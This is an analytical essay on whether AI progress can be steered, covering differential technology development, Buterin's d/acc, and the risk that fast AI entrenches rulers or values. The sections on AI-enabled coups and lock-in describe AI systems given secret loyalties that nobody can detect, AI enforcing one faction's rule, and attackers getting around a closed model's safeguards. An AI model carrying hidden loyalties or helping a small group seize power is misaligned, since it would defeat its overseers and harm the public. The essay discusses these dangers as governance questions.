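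Countries gave up chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, after using them for decades in refrigerators and spray cans. In 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, warned that these gases could destroy the ozone layer, which shields people from ultraviolet light. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, and every member of the United Nations eventually joined. It helped that companies could make substitutes, a few large firms dominated production, and the treaty restricted trade with countries that stayed out. Scientists could also check compliance by sampling the air. In 2018 they reported new emissions of one banned CFC, which were later traced largely to eastern China and then fell.

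AI shares some of these features. Few companies can make the most advanced chips, and the largest data centres use so much electricity that they are hard to hide. Narrower systems could also replace general ones for some purposes, such as predicting protein shapes. But no substitute does everything a general system could do, and air sampling cannot detect a dangerous model.

Far fewer countries have built nuclear weapons than people once expected, even though determinists cite them as a technology too advantageous to forgo. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s. Nine have them today, and South Africa built a small arsenal and then dismantled it. The difficulty of making enriched uranium or plutonium helped limit their spread. So did treaties, inspections and allies' promises of protection, which came too late to prevent the invention but still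 changed which countries have the weapons.

Chips, like uranium, are physical objects that come from only a few suppliers. A finished AI model is more like encryption software. Barnett and colleagues describe how the United States tried to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s and gave up within about five years as it spread over the internet. People may therefore be able to influence who trains the most powerful models, but a model is very hard to take back once someone releases it for anyone to copy.

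### The same valley, different lives

The third claim, that technology settles what kind of society people end up with, has some truth in it. *Water Above the Ocean*, a sympathetic critique that also takes a determinist view, points to research on farming. Rice needs shared irrigation, while a family can grow wheat more or less alone, and the two crops seem to have encouraged different societies. The paper also argues that some societies can hold out against technological pressure, sometimes for a very long time, just as plenty of the world's water stays in lakes and glaciers far from the sea. The Amish, for example, have kept their way of life in a rich industrial country.

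The best example in *Water Above the Ocean* is the end of British rule. Britain was probably going to lose its large colonies eventually, but anyone living in them would have cared a great deal about how they became independent. The American colonies left early, through war, while Canada and Australia left gradually. India's independence came with a partition that displaced millions of people and killed hundreds of thousands, and India still has border disputes with two nuclear-armed neighbours.

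Full automation could also lead to very different societies. Drago quotes an earlier article in which Matthew Barnett, a founder of Mechanize, guessed that wages had a one-in-three chance of falling below subsistence level within 20 years and a two-in-three chance within 100. Barnett and his colleagues expect most people to live well anyway, on investments, government support or charity. That would depend on who owns the machines and who can vote, which the technology doesn't determine. Drago and *Water Above the Ocean* both raise the concern that governments will take less care of citizens whose work they no longer need. The institutions that might prevent this need time to adapt, so even someone who thinks automation is certain has a reason to care about its pace.

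Drago also asks why Mechanize needs to recruit engineers if automation is inevitable. This is a weaker objection, because the founders openly want to bring it about sooner. They would need to show that automating sooner doesn't make the result worse. They devote most of their essay to whether full automation will happen and only a short passage to whether it is desirable.

### How much is left to steer

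If only the first claim is true, people can still influence when technologies arrive, in what order, who controls them and how they are used. If the second is also true, people can't change the order, but they can change the gaps between inventions and prepare institutions for each one. Only the third claim would leave people no choice except the pace, and it has the least evidence.

The order in which technologies arrive can matter a great deal, even if people eventually invent all of them. Suppose a tool for making deadly viruses and a defence against them will both exist by 2045. If the tool arrives ten years before the defence, and each unprotected year carries a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe, the total risk is 1 − 0.99^10, or about 9.6 per cent. With a gap of two years, it is about 2 per cent. If the defence comes first and works, people avoid that risk altogether.

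## Is it better to change the order in which technologies arrive than the overall pace?

Differential technology development means trying to develop protective technologies before the dangerous ones they guard against. Bostrom named the idea in 2002 in *Existential Risks*, where he proposed slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that make other technologies less hazardous.

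He started with the weakness of bans. A ban on ozone-destroying chemicals helps even if some people break it, because a little cheating does only a little damage, but a single breach of a ban on tiny robots that copy themselves in the wild could kill everyone. He thought it was probably impossible to stop any technology with large commercial potential, though people could still affect how fast each one develops and perhaps which comes first. In biotechnology, that meant speeding up the development of vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors, and delaying biological weapons for as long as possible.

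Bostrom also wanted to hurry superintelligence because he expected it to speed up nanotechnology enough to shorten the time between the first dangerous replicators and an adequate defence. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, suspects that few people would now call work on superintelligence protective. He adds that faster nanotechnology makes things worse if it helps attackers more than defenders. Bostrom's list of protective technologies also included surveillance, which Nielsen expects to increase risk by default.

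In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom argued that people should learn how to control a superintelligence before anyone builds one. Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, developed the idea for research funders and regulators. They distinguish risk-increasing technologies from three kinds that reduce risk.

| Kind | How it reduces risk | Older example | Possible AI example |
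|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Changes the dangerous technology itself | Codes that lock nuclear weapons | Training a model to refuse to help attackers |
| Defensive | Protects people without changing the dangerous technology | Vaccines against an engineered virus | Repairing software before an AI system can attack it |
| Substitute | Provides the same benefit with less danger | Solar power in place of coal | A narrow tool in place of an autonomous agent |

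A safety technology may protect nobody if people don't use it properly. Sandberg notes in *Differential Technology Development* that the American military resented the nuclear codes, took years to adopt them properly, and may have set them to a row of zeros.

The approach requires people to foresee a danger and to have some control over timing. For example, cryptographers foresaw that a powerful enough quantum computer could break most of the encryption now in use, and the American standards agency published replacement methods in August 2024, before anyone had built such a machine. But a spy can copy encrypted files today and read them when the machine arrives, so the replacement came too late for some secrets. Late protection can still be worth having, as with clean energy, which came long after coal and oil. *Differential technology development* (2022), another version of the Sandbrink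 paper, finds that the approach can help even when a harmful technology has already spread widely.

### A three-year gap

Suppose a dangerous capability arrives in year 5 and a defence against it arrives in year 8. Each year in between carries a 2 per cent chance of catastrophe, and the danger ends when the defence arrives.

| Change | Danger arrives | Defence arrives | Unprotected years | Chance of catastrophe |
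|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Year 5 | Year 8 | 3 | 5.9% |
| Everything two years sooner | Year 3 | Year 6 | 3 | 5.9% |
| Every date halved | Year 2.5 | Year 4 | 1.5 | 3.0% |
| Only the defence three years sooner | Year 5 | Year 5 | 0 | 0% |
| Only the danger two years sooner | Year 3 | Year 8 | 5 | 9.6% |

Halving every date helps because the defence comes four years sooner and the danger only two and a half years sooner. This is a small version of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's case for speed, and it has the same weakness because it depends on the defence keeping up.

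If a project brings the danger forward by a years and the defence forward by b years, the unprotected period changes by a − b years. Bringing only the defence forward by one year shortens it from three years to two. General acceleration would have to make all development one and a half times as fast to achieve the same result. If people can identify a danger in advance, changing the order therefore looks much easier than changing the pace of the whole economy.

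General acceleration has the advantage that it can also shorten the unprotected period for dangers nobody has thought of. The order also matters less if the defence is poor. If it removes only 80 per cent of the yearly hazard, the remaining 0.4 per cent a year adds up to an 18 per cent chance of catastrophe over the next 50 years. That is three times the risk from the original gap, so a better defence could be worth more than an earlier one.

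The example also shows that a proposal to slow AI down can be about order. If AI development stops for two years while vaccine research, software repair and lawmaking continue, AI arrives later relative to all of them. A pause that also stopped the protective work would only postpone the same gap.

### Buterin's d/acc

Buterin's November 2023 essay, a response to Andreessen's manifesto, made the idea popular outside the small group of people who study existential risk. He wrote that "not just magnitude but also direction matters" and called his programme d/acc, where the d can stand for defensive, decentralised, democratic or differential.

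Buterin explained his view to 80,000 Hours with a drawing of three roads. On the techno-optimist's road, a bear is chasing the traveller and a bright castle lies straight ahead, so the traveller should run. The pessimist's road has no bear and leads to a dark castle, so it is better to stop. Buterin's own road has a bear behind and a fork ahead, with the bright castle at the end of one branch and the dark castle at the end of the other. The traveller has to keep moving and take the branch to the bright castle.

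Buterin's case for defence is partly political. In his 2023 essay, he cited Switzerland, which is hard to invade and has long had a decentralised government. In *d/acc* (2025), he argues that free and decentralised societies do best when defence is easy. Where attack is easy, he expects either repeated catastrophes or a protector who takes power and never gives it up.

He explains why the programme needs decentralisation and acceleration by considering what would happen without each. Without decentralisation, a central authority meant to protect everyone can make mistakes that affect everyone, and he points out that the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that Covid spreads through the air. Without acceleration, people lose the benefits of new technology, and whoever cheats on the slowdown gets ahead. He accepts that restraint can work for a time, as it has with nuclear weapons,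 but doesn't think it can last forever.

He illustrates the result with a pandemic in 2042. Buildings filter their air, pocket devices detect the virus, and about 60 per cent of people wear masks or stay home when the devices tell them to. With some invented numbers, we can see why this might be enough. Suppose each infected person would normally infect three others, and filters halve that to 1.5. If 60 per cent of people take precautions that cut their own spreading by 60 per cent, the figure falls to

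1.5 × (1 − 0.6 × 0.6) = 0.96

Each case then leads to fewer than one new case on average, and the outbreak dies out. None of the defences is especially good, nobody has to force anyone to use them, and most of them would work against a virus nobody had predicted.

### What if there isn't time?

The objection Buterin found most compelling came from people who work on AI safety. They argued that if human-level AI is three years away and superintelligence three years after that, people won't have time to fit every building with air filters and rewrite the world's software first. So they would also have to slow the dangerous technology.

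Buterin largely accepted this. He would start with legal liability, so that people who cause harm with AI have to pay for it. He particularly likes making users liable, because they would then prefer AI that does what they ask over AI that acts on its own. He also suggests making owners liable for equipment that an AI takes over, which would give hospitals and power companies a reason to improve their security. If liability weren't enough, he would support hardware controls that could cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two.

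He calls both measures stopgaps because, he estimates, a laptop will probably be able to do in five years whatever a supercomputer can do today. A delay therefore helps only if people use it to build defences, and d/acc needs some control over the pace of AI to have time to work.

Nielsen admires d/acc but thinks Buterin leaves open how to make safety profitable. Markets supply safety well when customers themselves bear an obvious risk. The de Havilland Comet, the first commercial jet airliner, never really recovered from three crashes in a year, and rival manufacturers quickly learned to build safer aircraft. But when the harm falls on strangers or comes decades later, few customers will pay to prevent it. Even the makers of Covid vaccines captured almost none of the value they created, Nielsen writes, and he thinks the world would be better off in the long run if they had made ten times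 the profit.

Private money has gone into some defensive work. Entrepreneur First, a company that helps people start businesses, launched a defensive acceleration programme after Buterin's essay, with an option to invest $250,000 in each start-up. Such investment suits products with paying customers, such as security software. For work without them, Buterin wants new ways of funding public goods. One method asks jurors to compare two projects at a time, then uses competing AI models to extend their judgments to thousands of other projects. He prefers small comparisons because people are bad at large ones. In a well-known study, people offered about $80 to save birds whether there were 2,000 or 200,000 of them. The method could help to divide money sensibly, but somebody would still have to provide it.

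### Bringing useful AI forward

Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) applies the same reasoning within AI. It recommends hurrying particular uses of AI that would help people to get through the arrival of more powerful systems:

- tools for understanding what is coming, such as AI forecasters and fact-checkers
- tools for reaching agreements, such as automated negotiators, or arms inspectors that could verify a treaty without leaking secrets
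- tools aimed at one danger, such as automated alignment research, or software that screens DNA orders for dangerous viruses.

Companies would eventually build most of these tools anyway, so Forethought thinks it's realistic to bring profitable ones forward by a few months and neglected ones by perhaps years, but not decades. To do this, a team could collect training data and write good tests before the underlying models are ready, or persuade an AI company to reserve computing power for the work.

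A few months could be enough to reverse the order in which two technologies arrive. Suppose AI models will be able to help design dangerous viruses in month 12 and to screen DNA orders reliably in month 15. If a team prepares the data and software in advance and saves four months, the screening will be ready in month 11. Estimates of how many months such preparation saves are still guesses.

People can also do this without everybody's agreement, whereas keeping a dangerous invention from the world usually requires everyone to hold back. Suppose 20 laboratories could each release a dangerous technology, and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of wrongly deciding that it is safe. The chance that at least one releases it is

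1 − 0.95^20 = 64 per cent

This is the unilateralist's curse. Sandberg points out that the same effect is a blessing for protective work. If 20 funders each have a 5 per cent chance of recognising a good defence, there is the same 64 per cent chance that at least one of them pays for it.

Forethought acknowledges that some of these tools could do harm. A small group could use better coordination to take power and keep it, and tools for making unbreakable commitments can also be used to make unbreakable threats. Forethought still suggests that around 30 per cent of people working on existential risk should move into this area now. That is a large share to move based on an untested estimate, but much less would be lost if a forecasting tool failed than if an international ban did.

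### Hacking as a test case

Developers can try to delay a dangerous capability by leaving material about it out of an AI model's training. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company's old model scores 30 per cent on a hacking test and its new one would score 90. The company removes material about cyberattacks from the training, and the new model scores 80. The score rises by 50 points instead of 60, so the company has prevented only a sixth of the increase. This could happen if most hacking skill comes with a model's general ability.

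The removal has a larger effect than that suggests, because the model now fails twice as often. If an attack needs five successful steps, and each succeeds at the rate measured on the test, the whole attack works 33 per cent of the time instead of 59. The difference matters less if the attacker can keep trying. If the company lets anyone download the model, others can also try to train the missing skills back in. Buterin calls this kind of extra training a "speed-bump", which is about right.

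Removing these skills could also hurt defenders, who need them to find flaws before attackers do. The company could train two versions and give the full one only to people who secure software, but it would then have to decide who counts as a defender.

Finding a flaw is also only part of the defence. AI can speed up the search, but website operators still have to install the repair once it is written. If word of the flaw leaks early, they have less time to install it safely.

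Defenders can get a head start if the strongest models are closed, meaning people can use them only through the company that runs them. The head start lasts at most until a downloadable model has the same hacking ability. It could end sooner, because attackers may get around a closed model's safeguards or steal the model.

Suppose attackers get a new AI capability six months after defenders do, and organisations need nine months to find and repair the flaws in their older systems. Those organisations are then exposed for three months. If AI development doubles in speed and the lag shrinks to three months, but the repairs still take nine, they are exposed for six. Defenders get the capability first in both cases, but the faster pace doubles the time they are exposed. So the pace still matters whenever part of the defence depends on people who can't work any faster.

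### Which side does a technology favour?

It is hard to decide which technologies to speed up, because those that seem defensive can also help an attacker. Nielsen gives the example of a shield against nuclear missiles. A country that can stop retaliation may be more willing to strike first. Even a vaccine, he notes, can help an attacker who has it and keeps it from everyone else. Informed people often tell him that the answer for a given technology is obvious, but they disagree with each other about what it is.

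Experts have badly misjudged the military effects of new technologies. Hiram Maxim, who invented the machine gun, said it would make war impossible. In the 1960s Soviet officials saw no military value in Pyotr Ufimtsev's work on surfaces that don't reflect radar, and let him publish it. American engineers translated his book and used it to develop the stealth bomber.

Sandberg thinks prediction is easier when the danger comes from a technology's defining feature. Physicists knew that nuclear bombs would be far more destructive than ordinary ones before anyone built one, because nuclear reactions release so much more energy than chemical ones. Prediction is also easier when a technology improves gradually or spreads slowly enough for people to watch its effects. General-purpose technologies are the hardest to judge, and AI is about as general as a technology can be. Classifying particular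 uses of AI, as Forethought does, therefore makes more sense than asking whether AI as a whole favours attack or defence.

AI may favour attackers in some of those uses. A company can easily measure whether a message changed somebody's mind and train a model to write more messages that do. It is much harder to measure whether the person should have changed their mind, so a model that protects people from manipulation is harder to train. People who want defences against AI propaganda may have to start work on them years earlier than they would on software repair.

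### When safety work speeds up the danger

Some protective methods also make the dangerous technology more useful. Paul Christiano and other researchers developed reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. They hoped it would help align AI with what people want, but it also made chatbots much better products. In 2022 OpenAI found that people preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. OpenAI also used the method for ChatGPT, which brought a great deal of investment into AI.

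The formula a − b can be used to judge such work. If a safety method brings reliable control of AI forward by 12 months and dangerous AI forward by 4, the unprotected period shrinks by 8 months. If the two numbers are reversed, it grows by 8 months. Nobody can measure either number well, and the people who estimate them often work for companies that profit from the capability. The formula also omits the effect on legislators, who in the first case have four fewer months before dangerous AI arrives, even though the unprotected period is shorter.

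Nielsen says that AI companies are right to argue that they need better systems to study alignment. But he expects those systems to lead to equally capable ones that nobody has aligned. Making one company's model obedient doesn't protect people from a rival's model, or from an army that wants obedience for its own purposes. Work such as securing hospitals' computers or detecting new viruses in sewage avoids much of this problem, because it would help no matter who built the dangerous system.

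### Who chooses?

Bostrom thought that technologies that help attack and defence equally could still be worth developing in "responsible" countries, because they would increase those countries' lead over potential enemies. But most governments consider themselves responsible, so adopting this as a public rule would justify nearly every weapons programme. Buterin wants protection that doesn't depend on the right people being in charge. He also expects governments to exempt their own armed forces from AI safety laws, although he thinks armed forces are the most likely source of an AI catastrophe.

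In 2023 Vitalik Buterin asked his Twitter followers nine times whether they would rather have one group monopolise advanced AI or have it delayed by ten years for everybody. The groups included companies, governments and international bodies, and a majority chose delay every time. Nielsen replied that people who follow the founder of a cryptocurrency are unusually likely to distrust central authority. But even a representative poll wouldn't settle who should decide what counts as defensive. At present, researchers, funders and companies make most of these decisions. For example, companies choose what to leave out of their models' training, and funders choose which defences to pay for. Nielsen thinks d/acc neglects everyone else, who experience technology as something other people do to them.

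Nielsen also worries about what he calls recipes for ruin, weapons that could destroy civilisation and that almost anybody could make if they knew how. If such a recipe exists and has no defence, developing other technologies first only postpones the danger, and he thinks the only sensible policy is for nobody to discover it. Somebody would then need the power to stop research worldwide, and Buterin doesn't trust any single group with that much power.

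## Does a faster transition make it likelier that bad values or rulers become permanent?

Anyone with the power to stop research worldwide could also use that power against elections, rivals and critics. Humanity might then survive for millions of years under a dictatorship that nobody could remove, which could make the future worth very little. That outcome counts as a success in models of survival odds. So even if a faster transition to powerful AI makes extinction less likely, it could still make the future worse.

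### Why past rulers lost control

In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill compares history to molten glass, which people can blow into many shapes until it cools and sets. Confucianism was one of many competing schools of thought in ancient China until Han dynasty emperors promoted it, and it stayed influential for about two thousand years.

Rulers have also used force to fix values in place. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill repeats the book's example of Pope Innocent III, whose crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France, killed about 200,000 people. By 1350 Catharism had disappeared from Europe. But Innocent couldn't protect his own doctrine permanently. About three centuries after the crusade, Martin Luther split the Church. Rulers have always died, their heirs have had different ideas, and new inventions and foreign enemies have upset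 their plans.

### How AI could remove those limits

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that artificial general intelligence could let a government preserve almost any set of goals, however complicated. MacAskill describes how a dominant government might do it:

1. It trains an AI to understand a constitution and to have the goal of enforcing it.
2. It stores exact copies of the AI in many places, so that no single disaster can destroy them all.
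3. It builds police and military AIs that obey the constitution and stop anyone from building AIs that don't.
4. As those AIs learn and change, it reloads an original copy to check whether they still have the same goals.

He compares the last step to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to ask what they meant by the American Constitution.

The copying works because digital information doesn't have to fade. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each bit in a copy has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping in a year. The government keeps nine copies, compares them every year, and corrects each bit to the majority value. An error survives only if at least five of the nine copies go wrong in the same place in the same year, which has a probability of about

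126 × (10^−6)^5 ≈ 1.3 × 10^−28

If an AI of a trillion bits is stored in nine copies, the chance of even one lasting error in a billion years is about one in eight million. This estimate assumes that errors occur independently in each copy, so it doesn't cover deliberate changes by somebody who can alter all nine.

Storage is therefore the easy part. The government would also need an AI that pursues exactly what the constitution's writers intended, and would have to prevent rebellion and outside attack. Finnveden and his co-authors think institutions built this way could last for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. Their argument depends on progress in alignment, so that progress would help a dictator too.

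MacAskill adds several other ways for values to last. Rulers might use medicine to avoid dying of old age, or run as software and copy themselves into every government post. People could design their successors to share their values, and a dictator who did this wouldn't need to spy on the population because no one would want to rebel. Some people might alter their own minds so that no evidence could change their religion or politics. And once people have invented nearly everything there is to invent, no new technology will unseat whoever is in charge.

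Leaders wouldn't need all this at the start. MacAskill imagines a world government that can hold power for 10 years, uses them to secure another 20, and uses those to secure another 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Suppose the leaders have a 20 per cent chance of losing power in the first period, and each period's tools halve the risk for the next. Their chance of never losing power is

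0.8 × 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 × … ≈ 65 per cent

If bad rulers faced a constant 20 per cent risk of losing power in each period, they would eventually fall. They would have a chance of lasting permanently if that risk fell fast enough, just as humanity has a chance of lasting survival if the yearly danger does.

This is a good argument that permanent rule is possible, but a much weaker one that it is likely. MacAskill's personal judgment is that events this century will remove about a third of the uncertainty (strictly, the variance) in how good the future will be, mostly through causes other than extinction or an AI takeover. Karnofsky has argued that AI could make this the most important century in history, but in *Weak point in “most important century”* he names lock-in as one of the weakest points of his case and calls his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy".

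### What speed adds

None of these mechanisms requires a fast transition. A dictator in 2150 could copy an AI's goals as exactly as one in 2030. Speed matters only if it changes who holds power when the tools arrive, or how well everyone else has prepared.

A faster transition favours whoever is in power at the start, whether a tyrant or a parliament, because they have less time to lose power before they get AI that can enforce their rule. For example, a government with a 7 per cent chance of falling each year has a 34 per cent chance of surviving until it gets such AI if that takes 15 years, and an 80 per cent chance if it takes three. MacAskill notes that the American founders' liberal values have lasted in recognisable form for 250 years, and might last far longer if the United States built the first superintelligence and wrote those values into its institutions. A slower transition gives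 more influence to later rulers, who may be better or worse.

Speed may also widen the gap between the leader and the rest. When two economies grow by 3 per cent a year, the one that is six months behind is about 1.5 per cent smaller. If both double every six months, the one behind is half the size of the leader. MacAskill expects the gap to grow even faster if AI improves AI, because progress would then accelerate.

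Suppose country A's capability is 1/(2 − t) after t years, and country B follows the same path half a year later, so its capability is 1/(2.5 − t). (Some physical limit would have to stop both curves before they became infinite.)

| Time | Country A | Country B | A's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.25 times |
| 1.5 years | 2 | 1 | 2 times |
| 1.9 years | 10 | 1.7 | 6 times |
| 1.99 years | 100 | 2.0 | 51 times |

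B never falls more than six months behind, but A could overpower it long before those six months are up.

Slowing both countries equally wouldn't shrink this gap. If AI progress took four times as long, A would still be 51 times as capable as B when A reached a capability of 100, but getting there would take almost eight years instead of two. B could use the extra years for things that don't slow down along with AI, such as building chip factories, spying or negotiating a treaty. But B would also be two years behind instead of six months, which would help anyone in A who needed time to exploit the advantage. The case for slowing down is stronger if the self-reinforcing progress in the table happens, which is still uncertain.

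Space could make a temporary lead permanent. The Sun gives off about a billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth, so the first country to collect much of it could outgrow all the others without attacking them. MacAskill also thinks distant star systems may be much easier to defend than to conquer. If so, whoever settles them first could keep them indefinitely.

People also need time to argue about values. In Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine a century of change in a decade and warn that by default there will be no time for "extended deliberation and slow trial and error". British Quakers, for example, first petitioned Parliament against the slave trade in 1783. Parliament banned the trade in 1807 and voted to abolish slavery in most of the empire in 1833. If an AI had begun permanently enforcing British law in 1790, it would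 have kept enforcing slavery after 1833.

That is a persuasive reason to keep laws open to change, but it only partly supports going slowly. AI could help people find and test arguments sooner, although it is harder to see how it could speed up the change of heart that turned abolition from a minority cause into a popular one. Values can also get worse over extra decades, as they did in Germany, which was less tolerant in 1935 than in 1925.

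### Fewer people to refuse an order

A coup normally needs a lot of help. In August 1991, Soviet officials tried to depose Mikhail Gorbachev, and failed partly because members of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could do the work of the people who might refuse. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) lists the three dangers they identify:

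- Developers could make AI systems loyal to one leader instead of to an institution.
- Somebody could give AI systems secret loyalties that nobody else can detect.
- A small group could have exclusive access to AI that is very good at strategy, hacking or designing weapons.

Speed most directly affects the advantage gained from exclusive access. If a company uses its best system internally for six months before anyone else has an equal, doubling the pace doubles the progress made in that time. Faster change also gives legislators and inspectors less time to work out who can give orders to military AI. Secret loyalties depend less on speed, because conspirators could spread them through an army over many years. A slower rollout would help expose them only if investigators used the extra time to look.

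An AI-enabled coup seems the most serious of the ways speed could worsen lock-in, because it needs only a short-lived advantage and people have often seized power when they could. No such coup has happened, so the evidence comes from ordinary coups and from reasoning about what AI could replace. The remedies MacAskill lists, such as buying military AI from several suppliers and requiring it to obey the law, would help at any pace but are harder to put in place in a hurry.

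### Does growth make people more tolerant?

A slow or stagnant economy may damage values as well. The economist Benjamin Friedman argued in *The Moral Consequences of Economic Growth* (2005) that people become more tolerant, fairer and more committed to democracy when most of them see their living standards rise. He thinks people compare their lives with both their own past and their neighbours' lives, and that when they are clearly better off than they used to be, they mind less if others catch up.

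Most of Friedman's evidence is historical. Segregation laws spread through the American South around the hard times of the 1890s, and the major civil rights laws followed two decades of rapid growth. He admits that the Great Depression doesn't fit this pattern, since Americans responded with the New Deal. Many Germans responded to the same slump by voting for the Nazis.

Statistical work partly supports him. In *Going to Extremes* (2016), Manuel Funke, Moritz Schularick and Christoph Trebesch found that far-right parties' votes in 20 rich democracies rose by about 30 per cent on average after financial crises between 1870 and 2014. Ordinary recessions had no comparable effect, which suggests that slow growth alone may not explain the rise. In *Income and Democracy* (2008), Daron Acemoglu and colleagues found that richer countries are more democratic, but countries don't reliably become more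 democratic as their incomes rise.

This is fair evidence that a long slump would be dangerous, but it hardly suggests that growth of 20 per cent a year would make people kinder than growth of 3 per cent. Slowing the most advanced AI also needn't cause a slump, because businesses could spend years finding uses for the systems they already have. And Friedman's explanation works only if most people share in the gains. If AI doubled national income while wages fell, many workers would feel poorer than before and see others getting richer, the combination he expects to make people intolerant.

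### What could happen during a long pause

Holding back AI for decades would give present rulers longer to entrench themselves by ordinary means. MacAskill names Russia, China, India, Hungary, Turkey and Belarus as countries whose leaders have recently extended their power. But opponents would also have longer to remove such leaders, so it isn't clear whether a pause would make entrenchment more or less likely. Predicting whether a pause would improve or worsen values requires a good forecast of politics over several decades, which nobody has.

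The controls that enforce a pause are a clearer danger, as Bostrom warned, because the leaders of a body that can shut down any data centre in the world may find reasons to keep that power. MacAskill favours slowing the intelligence explosion, a period in which AI rapidly improves AI, because that would delay many irreversible decisions at once. But he also sees a strong risk that plans for a single leading country or project would end in autocracy. He prefers plans that divide power, for example among several companies in one country or a coalition of democracies. His January 2026 articles, listed on Forethought's *William MacAskill* page, include one on AGI and world government and another on a global convention to govern the intelligence explosion.

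International controls don't have to lead to tyranny. The International Atomic Energy Agency has inspected nuclear sites for decades without becoming a world government. But it couldn't stop North Korea, which expelled its inspectors in 2002 and tested a bomb four years later. An agency strong enough to stop North Korea would be more of a threat to everyone else.

### Losing control slowly

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that people could permanently lose control of their societies without a coup or a sudden jump in AI's abilities. In their view, economies, governments and cultures now serve human interests tolerably well largely because all three need people. In the United States, wages and other payments for work have made up around 60 per cent of national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent. Governments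 need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, which gives even autocrats a reason to keep the public reasonably content.

AI could remove those needs one at a time. A firm that replaces its managers with better and cheaper AI outcompetes one that doesn't. As firms hire fewer people, the government collects more of its tax from AI companies and less from workers, so it has less reason to listen to them. The companies use their profits to influence laws and public opinion, which makes it harder for voters to reverse the process. People may have sensible reasons for what they do at every step.

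The result might be comfortable at first. Kulveit and colleagues describe a world in which people live well on investments or state support while their share of economic decisions shrinks towards zero. They compare this to the situation of Indigenous cultures in North America, whose artists can now make and share more work than ever, but whose members have little influence over the states they live in. In the worse version, AI businesses outbid people for land and energy until many can't afford necessities, even though the economy is booming.

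Oil states are a partial test, because they still need soldiers and police. Governments that live on oil revenue depend less on their citizens' work and taxes, and political scientists have found that they tend to be less democratic. Norway is an exception, but it was a stable democracy long before it found oil in 1969, so its voters could decide what to do with the money. This suggests that the order of events may matter more than the pace, and that people do better if they secure their rights while others still need their labour.

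A slow transition gives legislators longer to act, but they may never be alarmed enough to do so if labour's share of income falls by only half a point a year. Kulveit and colleagues write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process, and that aligning each AI with its owner's wishes wouldn't be enough.

They do think speed makes one part of the problem worse. Ideas compete for attention, and AI could invent and test new ones far faster than people can. That could produce better propaganda and more addictive entertainment before people learn to resist them, as people slowly learned to recognise spam. They count this as a separate danger that would remain even if human tastes still determined which ideas spread.

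The argument about gradual disempowerment is based on incentives, with little direct evidence so far. A critique, *Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026), points out that it assumes uninterrupted AI progress. If AI stalled before it could replace most workers, people would keep much of their bargaining power. Still, the original argument is strong enough to rule out the idea that a slow transition is safe merely because it is slow.

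### When users and chatbots learn from each other

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, studied how people use chatbots, looking for an early form of lock-in. Developers train language models on what people write and prefer. The models then influence their users, whose later messages help train the next model. Users may take a chatbot's agreement as independent evidence when it partly reflects their own opinions and those of people like them, so they may all become more confident without learning anything new.

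In their mathematical model, one AI and N − 1 people estimate an unknown number. The AI gives each person's opinion a weight λ₁, and each person gives the AI's opinion a weight λ₂. A weight of 1 means trusting the other's opinion as much as one's own. The group settles confidently on a wrong answer if

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

With 100 people, a false consensus forms if both weights are slightly above 0.1. With weights of 0.09, the product is 0.81 and the group finds the truth. In a larger group, people usually give each voice less weight, so the condition doesn't automatically hold for millions of users. The formula has no term for how often developers update the AI. More frequent updates would bring a false consensus sooner, but whether one forms depends on trust.

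The researchers next ran simulations in which a small language model played 100 people with opinions on four topics from a Reddit debating forum, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. In each round, the simulated people consulted an "authority" whose only information was a summary of their own views. On all four topics, the group converged near one extreme. However, the researchers told the simulated people how much to trust the authority and never gave them new evidence, which makes the result less alarming.

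Their real-world data came from WildChat, a record of 837,989 conversations between 167,062 people and versions of ChatGPT over about a year. They removed messages that looked automated and focused on concepts about morality, politics or religion. They then measured how closely related the concepts in people's messages were, and checked whether the trend changed on the day a new version of the model replaced an old one.

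On their main measure, diversity turned downward at all three updates they could test. Over the whole period, it fell among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 Turbo users. When they followed the most active 1 per cent of users, all six measures pointed towards less diversity after updates, but only two results were statistically significant.

Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence, and they don't know why the drops happened. An updated model might attract different tasks. People can also write about a narrower range of subjects without coming to agree on them, and agreement isn't bad if they agree on the truth. The study gives a reason to watch for the effect, but it is far from showing that chatbots are making anyone's values permanent.

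### A very long time to think

Some philosophers have proposed that humanity should first make itself safe and then take its time deciding what to do next. *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) reproduces a definition of this period from the Global Priorities Institute, a research centre at Oxford. During the long reflection, which might last tens of thousands of years, people would work out what is ultimately valuable before doing anything irreversible, such as spreading to the stars. If the future could last billions of years, this wait would take up very little of it.

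The economist Robin Hanson thinks it would be a terrible idea to put off irreversible changes during centuries of reflection. Ordinary life is full of small choices that add up to changes too hard to undo, as when people built cities around the car. Preventing all such changes would take a far more intrusive world government than preventing nuclear war or pandemics. People might also grow so used to a static world that they never wanted to leave it. If ending the reflection required near-unanimous agreement, a small group could block it forever, which would itself be a form of lock-in.

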